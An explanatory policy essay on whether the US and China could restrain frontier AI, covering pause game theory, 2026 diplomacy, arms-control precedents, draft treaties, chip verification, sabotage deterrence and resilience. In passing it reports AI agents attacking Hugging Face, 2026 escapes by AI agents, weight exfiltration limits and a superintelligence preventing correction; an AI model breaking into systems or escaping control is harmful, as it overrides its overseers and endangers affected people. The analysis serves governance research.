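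However, catching up may not be enough to win. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader still reaches the highest level first after it restarts on schedule. The follower therefore has much less reason to cheat unless a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because a country can use it to attack.

Fear of AI can also weaken an agreement. If a two-sided race is about 80% likely to end in catastrophe, as in the simulations, the leader would rather stay paused than race, even if the follower cheats. A follower that knows this can cheat without expecting the leader to race in response. At that level of risk, Gan finds that cooperation is possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4, after safety research has made a race survivable enough for the leader's threat to be believable. Fear helps an agreement more reliably if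 governments think that racing is dangerous even when only one side does it.

The leader could also gain time by protecting its methods. In the simulations, halving diffusion adds 2.9 months to the follower's catch-up time. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, a rough stand-in for chip controls, adds 1.3 months. This ranking depends on the assumption that followers learn most of what they know from the leader. China's much smaller stock of chips probably makes a pause easier to protect today than it would be if the two sides had equal stocks, which is a reason to negotiate early.

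### Talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese leaders have discussed AI since 2023, but they have not agreed to limit its development. At a meeting in California that November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping approved talks on AI. Four people who attended the first round, in Geneva in 2024, told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the Chinese naturally see any American proposal to restrict a capability "as being a trap".

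The two sides still reached an understanding in Peru in November 2024, which the newspaper describes as an agreement to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The White House's statement at the time was narrower and referred to human control over the decision to use them. Neither side could check whether the other was keeping the promise, but keeping it required little sacrifice, since no government wants a software error to start a nuclear war. A promise to stop training more powerful models would require a much greater sacrifice and would be more tempting to break.

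Sullivan urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks, but he said it didn't seem particularly interested until Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments in the spring of 2026. At a Beijing summit in May, the two countries agreed to a new round of AI safety talks. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported in September that officials had also discussed AI during trade negotiations.

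Later that month, Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) says the summit produced no major breakthroughs. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House called the continuing talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the two sides would meet by November.

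A channel for reporting AI incidents could stop one country from mistaking an accident for an attack. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese hospital's network, Washington could tell Beijing that nobody had ordered it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on which incidents to report to each other, and would probably need technical staff to do it. Even a willing government might not learn of an incident in time to give a warning. OpenAI, for example, took more than a week to notice its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

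Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the September results might already be close to the most that the two countries' relations allow. China is close enough to the lead to believe it can catch up, which makes it harder to agree on limits. But he thought dialogue could still help both governments understand the risks. If each learned that the other was seriously worried about losing control of AI, it would have more reason to expect restraint.

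Trump and Xi next met on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Three days earlier, the United States had announced its restrictions on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies, and China's foreign and commerce ministries had objected. At the meeting, Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against AI's risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). In a speech at the summit, Trump called AI "almost completely good" but said people had to be careful with it. He said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" that could control or stifle the technology.

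Trump sounded more willing to make a deal with China alone. Back in Washington on 20 November, he said he and Xi had agreed to set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that nobody had announced what the guardrails would be, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would work. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included this. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

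Xi's and Trump's positions suit their countries' places in the AI race. A country that is behind loses little by calling for restraint, while the country ahead has more to lose from global rules. So Xi's words are weak evidence that China would accept inspectors, and Trump's speech is weak evidence that the United States would refuse any agreement with China. A better test is whether either government offers to show the other something it would rather keep secret.

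### The United Nations and the AI summits

Forums that include more countries have even less power over AI developers. In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Both deal only with non-military AI, and neither can inspect a data centre or limit which models anyone trains. China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai, while the Trump administration has rejected central control of AI by international bodies.

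At the first AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, the United States and China both signed a declaration that the most advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. Later summits focused more on economic benefits. In Paris in 2025, China signed the final statement, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. These meetings can help governments agree about the danger, which matters in an assurance game, but they don't give governments a way to check on each other.

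### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear treaties show that rivals can agree to limit a technology they both value. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to freeze the number of missile launchers they had and not to interfere with each other's satellites, which could count missile silos. But the agreement did not limit warheads, so both sides put several on each missile and their arsenals kept growing. AI could likewise keep improving under a limit on training compute if developers responded by working more on better methods or longer inference.

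Later treaties let inspectors in. Under New START, which took effect in 2011, American and Russian inspectors could choose one of the other side's missiles and count its warheads under covers that hid their design. This addresses Coe and Vaynman's problem well, because the inspectors learned little beyond the number of warheads. AI has no equally simple number to count, because counting chips doesn't show what they are doing.

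New START also shows that inspections can end for reasons unrelated to whether they work. Inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic, Russia suspended its participation in 2023 during the war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026. When Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in November, they agreed only to keep discussing nuclear risks, KJZZ reported.

Inspectors looking for secret bomb programmes can concentrate on plutonium and enriched uranium, which are hard to make and cannot be copied. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats about eight kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb. It aims to detect missing material within a month if a state could quickly use it in a weapon, and within a year if it needs much more processing. Iraq nevertheless hid a weapons programme from the agency before 1991, and North Korea left the main nuclear treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb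 three years later.

Iran's nuclear programme is a real example of a shrinking response window. American officials estimated that the 2015 nuclear deal kept Iran about a year away from having enough material for one bomb. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran then installed better centrifuges and built up its stock of enriched uranium. By 2023 a Pentagon official put the time at about 12 days. Centrifuges shortened Iran's path to a bomb much as extra chips shorten a cheat's path in Gan's model. The 2015 deal limited centrifuges for this reason, and an AI pause that also limited new chips would keep its response window open longer.

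### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992.

Governments spent years negotiating an inspection system for biological weapons, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials said it would not catch cheats and would expose defence and commercial secrets. Both objections fit Coe and Vaynman's problem, since inspectors would have learned enough to threaten a country's security without being able to confirm that it was complying. The same laboratory equipment can make vaccines and weapons, so even a careful visit may not show which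 one a country is making.

Like the equipment used in biology, AI chips can do both harmless and dangerous work. But a frontier training run is still much easier to detect than a germ weapons laboratory, which can be small. This advantage will shrink as training gets cheaper, and an agreement that had to cover very small clusters would face most of the problems that have left the Biological Weapons Convention without inspectors.

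### The ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the most successful of these agreements. It has phased out almost 99% of the chemicals it controls, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Only a few companies made most of them, and substitutes became available. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and richer members helped poorer ones pay for the change. Gan cites the economist Scott Barrett's argument that environmental treaties work when the terms give countries their own reasons to join and comply.

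Scientists could also catch cheats without entering anyone's factory. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Using measurements from South Korea and Japan, they traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions soon fell.

The supply of AI chips is even more concentrated than the supply of CFCs was, and governments could refuse chips to countries that stayed out of an agreement. But foreign scientists can't detect secret training by measuring chemicals in the air, as they can with CFC production. Frontier AI also has no obvious substitute, whereas companies that gave up CFCs could sell other coolants. A country that gives up the most capable models may end up weaker than a rival that cheats.

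### How different AI is

Dasdan argues that AI is harder to control than nuclear, biological and chemical weapons on every dimension that helped governments control those weapons. According to the paper, this is partly because civilian and military AI cannot be separated, verification is impossible, entry is cheap and AI has no substitute. The argument seems too strong, since training frontier models is still expensive and inspectors could at least count the largest computing clusters. Entry is also cheap in biology, and its equipment has both civilian and military uses, so AI differs less from biological weapons than from nuclear ones.

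Dasdan also points to the war in Ukraine, where both sides increased their drone use from dozens a month to thousands within two years while diplomats discussed limits on such weapons. This shows how fast restraint can disappear once fighting starts, but it is weaker evidence about whether states at peace could agree on limits.

A bomb takes roughly as much plutonium as it did decades ago, but the compute needed to train an AI model of a given ability is falling, so a treaty with a fixed compute limit could be out of date before most countries had ratified it. The Montreal Protocol offers a partial solution. Its members can speed up the phase-out of chemicals already on its list by a vote that binds them all, without ratifying a new treaty. The United States and China could give a joint technical body similar power to lower a compute limit, though they would have to trust it with a decision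 that could affect which of them stayed ahead.

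## What partial control could achieve, and at what cost

Governments that wanted to hold AI back could start from a draft agreement that Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025. It is the most detailed proposal of its kind, and it includes a joint technical body with the power to lower a compute limit. It would fall well short of full control, because it does not restrict small clusters and lets people keep using existing models.

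### A draft treaty for a halt

The United States and China would jointly govern the agreement, and other countries could join. The head of the technical body could lower a compute limit at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both governments approved it. The limit could therefore keep up with better training methods, as long as neither government saw an advantage in blocking the change.

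The draft's ban on training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations is strict, since researchers think GPT-4 took about twenty times as many. For a run between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, a developer would have to show its code and data to the technical body, use only approved methods, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. By mid-2025 developers had already trained 50 to 100 models above the limit, and the weights of many are public. Scher and colleagues don't try to stop people from running these models, but they would ban further training of any of them with more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations.

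The agreement would require every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a declared and monitored site within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a bigger data centre and use them remotely. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory until they are installed, and members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to countries outside the agreement.

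Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations and years to perform 10<sup>24</sup>. They think inspectors could easily find a site with 100,000 chips and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be hard to find. The limit is well below the size that inspectors could reliably detect. Most companies and universities would probably obey it anyway, but governments would have to accept some undeclared clusters.

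Better methods would gradually make those clusters more dangerous, so the draft also restricts research on more efficient ways to train general-purpose models, training across scattered sites, and the design of faster AI chips. Work on particular uses, such as drug discovery, would stay legal. The "born secret" doctrine is a precedent in American law. It makes some information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produces it. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether the doctrine is constitutional, because the government dropped a 1979 case that might have tested it.

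Members would punish violations at home and use diplomacy and sanctions against other countries. If those measures failed, members could "disrupt, slow, or impede" a dangerous project. The halt would last until researchers had a years-long record of solving alignment problems, which might take decades. Scher and colleagues accept that people would lose the benefits of better AI in the meantime, that the United States would give up its lead, and that secrets might leak through inspections. They also accept that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist.

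### Plan A

The AI Futures Project would rather slow AI development than stop it. Its *AI 2040* is a year-by-year scenario, called Plan A, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that *AI 2040*'s six authors, including former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, want to slow research, make AI companies more open, and spread power across more companies and countries.

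*Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten post by a contributor to the plan, explains the main steps. The two governments take joint control of the chip supply, trace the chips already sold, and move nearly all of them into data centres that each other's auditors can inspect. Companies keep training models there, under a capability limit that both governments raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they pause at AI that matches the most gifted humans and set vast numbers of copies to work on alignment.

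Plan A has no long halt because it expects the agreement to fall apart eventually, as the Iran deal and New START did. It uses the time to make progress on alignment rather than risk ending up back at the start. But a late collapse of Plan A could be more dangerous than an early collapse of a halt. If Scher and colleagues' agreement failed after a few years, countries would resume development with models close to today's. If Plan A failed in 2036, both sides would have AI at the level of human geniuses and far more chips.

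An agreement that might collapse can still be worth making. Suppose a race carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, an agreement that holds would lower the risk to 5%, and one that collapses would raise it to 12% because developers would resume the race in a hurry. The agreement reduces the total risk if it has at least a 29% chance of holding. If a collapse would raise the risk to 20%, the agreement needs at least a 67% chance of holding.

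Hidden chips are another weak point. Astral Codex Ten reports that the AI Futures Project expects governments to trace about 98.5% of existing chips, and thinks a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. At the end of 2025, the untraced 1.5% would have been equivalent to about 330,000 H100s, enough for two Grok 4-scale training runs at once.

Whether a hidden project would need a decade depends on how fast training methods improve. Suppose a country could build a superintelligence in one year with all its chips, but signs the agreement and hides 1.5% of them. If methods never improved, the hidden chips would take 67 years to do the same work. If efficiency tripled every year, they would take about four years. They would take more than ten years only if efficiency improved by less than about 36% a year, slower than any of the central estimates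 of recent progress. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that its team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

Scher and colleagues would forbid the most dangerous kinds of research, while Plan A would rely on controls over large computing clusters and require companies to publish their methods. Publication makes discovering a better method less profitable, because rivals can copy it, and it avoids the need to police what scientists tell one another. However, a secret project could use every published discovery.

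Plan A also depends on keeping genius-level AI inside its data centres. According to Astral Codex Ten, connections to the outside would be so slow that copying out a model's weights would take decades. For a one-terabyte model and a twenty-year copying time, the limit would be about 13 kilobits a second, enough for roughly 400 words or parts of words each second, shared among all users. Much larger models would allow faster connections, but a data centre that served millions of customers would still be hard to seal this tightly.

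Around 2040, if the governments were convinced that their AI was aligned, they would give it the final say over matters such as the use of nuclear weapons, while people kept control of ordinary policy. This would carry the dangers of a superintelligent guardian.

Politicians might not follow the plan even if they shared its fears. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement doubts that the US government would leave such a powerful technology in private hands, and asks why it wouldn't take over the companies. Kokotajlo tells those who fear stagnation that a slowdown could still bring extraordinary growth. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* summarises his view that world output might double every year, a forecast few economists would accept without strong evidence.

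### How inspectors could check

Inspectors would have to find out what the declared chips are doing and make sure that nobody has a large number of undeclared ones.

Counting declared chips requires little new technology. Inspectors can compare serial numbers with factory and sales records, then use cameras and seals to check whether anyone has moved the hardware. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites. Existing power meters and network monitors can give a rough idea of how heavily the chips are being used.

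It is harder to tell what work the chips are doing. Training usually needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so inspectors could replace the fast cables in a data centre with slow ones. People could then keep using existing models there, but couldn't easily train large new ones. Scher and colleagues base this on 2025 methods, and progress in distributed training could make slower cables less effective as a limit.

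A more precise method is to rerun some of the work. The operator declares what its chips did and keeps sealed records. Inspectors choose pieces at random, repeat them on hardware both sides trust, and compare the results. If 1% of the declared pieces are false, inspectors who check 300 have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>) of picking at least one false piece. A trusted machine could report only whether the results matched, so inspectors could check compliance without seeing the operator's code or data. But the records would have to cover everything the chips did, and the comparison would have to allow for small differences that occur when chips repeat a calculation.

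The tools for doing this are still in development. Amodo, which develops such tools, says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it wants to be able to verify that a data centre is running a particular tested model, or training one with agreed code and data. Some of its methods would need power monitors, devices that copy network traffic, and a way to prove that a machine's memory has been erased. Amodo is asking companies and governments which claims matter most, because some tools can check only one kind of claim.

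Chips could also help monitor themselves. For example, a server at a known place could check a chip's location by sending it a coded question. Since no signal travels faster than light, a correct answer within two milliseconds would show that the chip was within 300 kilometres of the server. Other mechanisms could record a chip's work or disable a chip that lacked a valid licence. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that versions robust enough for use between competing states would take two to five years to develop, though weaker ones might be ready within months. They hope engineers could add such mechanisms to existing chips in one or two years.

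Barnett warns that current mechanisms are mostly prototypes and demonstrations, and that they would have to withstand attacks by governments. Until they can, inspectors may have to stay at the data centres. If that isn't enough, a country could switch off its chips and let rivals confirm that the chips have no power. That would be convincing, but nobody could use them for medicine or business.

To find undeclared chips and secret projects, governments would rely mainly on satellites, intelligence agencies, financial records, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. These detection methods exist, but they aren't dependable. Tens of thousands of people worked on the Soviet biological weapons programme, and Western governments learned its true scale only after a senior scientist,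 Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

Proving that a model has been deleted is an unsolved problem, and it is unclear how inspectors would tell dangerous uses of a model from harmless ones. Companies already try to detect customers who want help with biological weapons, but an inspector might also have to notice that a model was designing its successor. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from Oxford, adds that states would strongly resist detailed checks on mobile devices that use AI, such as weapons. Inspectors can visit a data centre repeatedly, but an army won't want its rivals to examine the software in its drones.

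### How governments could lose the option

These tools will be of little use if they arrive after AI development has become too difficult to restrain. Barnett lists fifteen developments that could cause this and sorts them into four groups. The table shows how reversible he considers them.

| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | People learn to defeat chip monitoring | Governments lose track of existing chips or of new production | |
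| Training limits | | Distributed training improves; research restrictions fail | Training gets more efficient; new kinds of AI need less training compute |
| Dangerous models | | | Somebody builds one, releases one, or releases one that can survive by itself |
| Politics | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; threats of enforcement aren't credible | Society comes to depend on AI; power spreads to more countries, or the US and China go to war | |

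The political developments are easier to reverse than most of the technical ones, but they can lead to changes that are hard to reverse. For example, a government that refuses inspectors this year can admit them next year, but inspections will no longer be enough if somebody builds a catastrophically dangerous model in the meantime.

Dependence on AI could grow even if nobody opposes restraint in principle. Limits become more expensive as companies, hospitals and armies build their work around AI and investors put money into data centres. Barnett therefore thinks a restraint agreement should let people keep using existing models, as Scher and colleagues propose. He also expects AI companies to lobby against limits, perhaps with help from their own persuasive systems.

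Barnett sees no clear point of no return. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, what a model will be able to do before somebody trains it, or how to measure whether it could drive dangerous AI research without people. A government that waits for certainty may learn that it has passed the point of no return only when it is too late to act. But these unknowns also make it impossible to say how soon that point will come, and Barnett gives no date.

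Barnett, who works at the same institute as Scher and helped write the draft agreement, favours preparing for restraint. His advice is more modest than the draft, and people who oppose a halt could accept much of it. He wants governments to trace existing chips, require location checks on new ones, pay for research on monitoring, and make developers report dangerous capabilities. He also suggests that small customers rent chips instead of buying them. This would make chips easier to track but give more power to the few companies that already own most of the world's AI hardware.

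### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

States might also hold one another back without an agreement. In 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one state seemed close to dominating the others with AI, its rivals would sabotage its AI projects, starting with covert cyberattacks and going as far as bombing data centres if necessary. States would therefore expect to gain nothing by trying. The three think the great powers are already in roughly this position.

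MAIM doesn't require trust, a treaty or foreign inspectors. It might make inspections more attractive, since a state that could prove it was not building a superintelligence would be less likely to be attacked. Any agreement to restrain AI would probably need a similar threat against states that openly broke it.

An important weakness of the comparison with nuclear deterrence is that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas a dangerous AI project may look much like the development of the next commercial model. Rivals who wait for clear evidence may act too late, but if they act on weak evidence, they may attack a harmless project. Even a 2% yearly chance of an attack caused by a false alarm adds up to a 33% chance of at least one such attack over twenty years.

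Sabotage may also only delay AI development. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, broke roughly a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran soon replaced them and later installed many more. Developers could keep copies of a model's weights outside the data centre, so an attack there might destroy the chips but not the model. Rivals would still gain time if replacement chips were scarce.

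Plan A includes a version of this idea, called "mutually assured compute destruction", with data centres that are deliberately easy to destroy. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that this could make a crisis more dangerous. A country can retaliate with nuclear missiles that survive a first strike, but not with a data centre that has been seized or destroyed, so each side would have a reason to act first. Friedman adds that the plan treats the countries hosting these data centres as convenient locations, although their governments have their own interests.

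MAIM is probably more credible against a huge, visible project with a fairly clear purpose than against a small or secret one, because rivals can't deter a project they don't expect to find.

### The surveillance that full control might require

Full control would have to reach small and secret projects too. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considers what such control would require if an ordinary person could use some new technology to destroy a city or worse. A few people in any large population would probably want to, so deterring most of them wouldn't be enough. Society would need to notice almost every attempt, in every country, in time to stop it.

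As an extreme example, Bostrom imagines everybody wearing a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that are always on. AI analyses the recordings and alerts human officers to suspicious behaviour. He calculates that if the system cost about $140 per person each year, it would take up less than 1% of world output. He does not claim that the world definitely needs such a system, and he recognises that a tyrant could use one to stay in power.

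False alarms, detection and oversight may be bigger difficulties than money. If AI wrongly flagged one in every 100,000 of the world's eight billion people each day, officers would have to deal with about 80,000 false alarms a day. They would also have to recognise when someone was building a dangerous AI, which can look like any other programming. The system would need an authority able to enter any home or military laboratory in the world, and nobody could inspect that authority without its consent.

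Agreed restraint needs much less surveillance as long as dangerous training still takes thousands of chips. But even Scher and colleagues' draft would let two governments, one of them authoritarian, decide what AI research anyone may do. They recognise that states could abuse the power to track researchers and centralise chips, but argue that a race would concentrate power far more, because whoever controlled the first aligned superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people, might control everything. They suggest shared authority, narrow legal powers and openness as safeguards.

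This is a reasonable reply if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon. If it isn't, the public would be accepting new controls on research to prevent a concentration of power that was not imminent. Governments also tend to keep emergency powers after the emergency ends, so it would help if each restriction expired unless legislators renewed it.

### Resilience and its limits

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case against comprehensive control in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because people and organisations are slow to adopt new tools. They doubt that AI could suddenly become an uncontrollable superintelligence, and think people can keep advanced AI in check with methods such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may access.

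Narayanan and Kapoor oppose nonproliferation, meaning policies that keep powerful AI in a few hands. Such policies are hard to enforce because knowledge spreads and training gets cheaper. They also create single points of failure. If only three companies may build powerful models, a mistake or a theft at one of them affects everyone, and outsiders have less experience and weaker tools for responding. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, the ability to limit harm and recover from it whatever its source. Ways to build it include better cybersecurity, stronger democratic institutions, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government.

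Some argue that defences often work better at the point of attack than inside a model. When someone asks a model to write a persuasive email, the request doesn't show whether they are a salesman or a thief, but an email service can look for suspicious links and senders. A company that makes DNA can check if an order would help build a dangerous virus, whether or not the customer used AI.

The events of 2026 give this view some support. Ordinary precautions would apparently have prevented or shortened several of the escapes by AI agents, and public attention led developers to improve their monitoring. But resilience depends on organisations actually taking such precautions. The same events show that leading companies don't always do so, and many organisations are still slow to install software patches.

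Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks may be cheap to carry out and almost impossible to defend against. They give biological weapons as a possible example and think that at least one such technology is overwhelmingly likely. They offer no calculation for that judgement, but the worry doesn't depend on it. Suppose defences stop 99% of attempts at some catastrophe. After 100 attempts, there is a 63% chance that at least one has succeeded. Society can repair the damage from a serious cyberattack and learn from it, but stopping 99% of attempts is not enough if one success could kill everyone.

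Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether people would get a second chance. Resilience works well against harms that start small, leave survivors and give people a chance to learn, but poorly against a superintelligence that prevents people from correcting it. Narayanan and Kapoor think that danger is too speculative to justify drastic policies that are certain to do harm, while Scher and colleagues think even a 10% chance of extinction would justify them.

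### The four approaches compared

| Approach | What it could stop | What it would miss | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full control | Dangerous AI development by anyone, if it worked | Mistakes and abuse by those in charge | Constant surveillance and a concentration of power that people might never undo |
| Agreed restraint | Frontier-scale training in member countries, perhaps for years | Small or hidden clusters, models already public, and countries that leave | Lost benefits from better AI, limits on research, exposed secrets, and a more dangerous race if it collapses |
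| National regulation | Careless development and release by companies within the law's reach | Foreign developers and secret government projects | Compliance costs, some loss of speed, and possible protection for the largest companies |
| Resilience | Damage from many cyberattacks, outbreaks and accidents | AI that people can't stop, and attacks that are much easier than defence | Continuing investment, and years of exposure before protections are in place |

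Governments can combine these approaches. Restraint would need national laws that bind companies, and resilience would limit the harm from projects that inspectors missed. Friedman, who doubts that Plan A is politically possible, still thinks the United States and China could notify each other about large projects, allow limited access to declared civilian clusters, and agree on tests for particular catastrophic abilities. Each step would let the two governments practice checking on each other before either had to stop anything. Whether they could later sustain a joint pause would depend on how quickly they could detect cheating, as in Gan's model, and on how many chips each had added by then.
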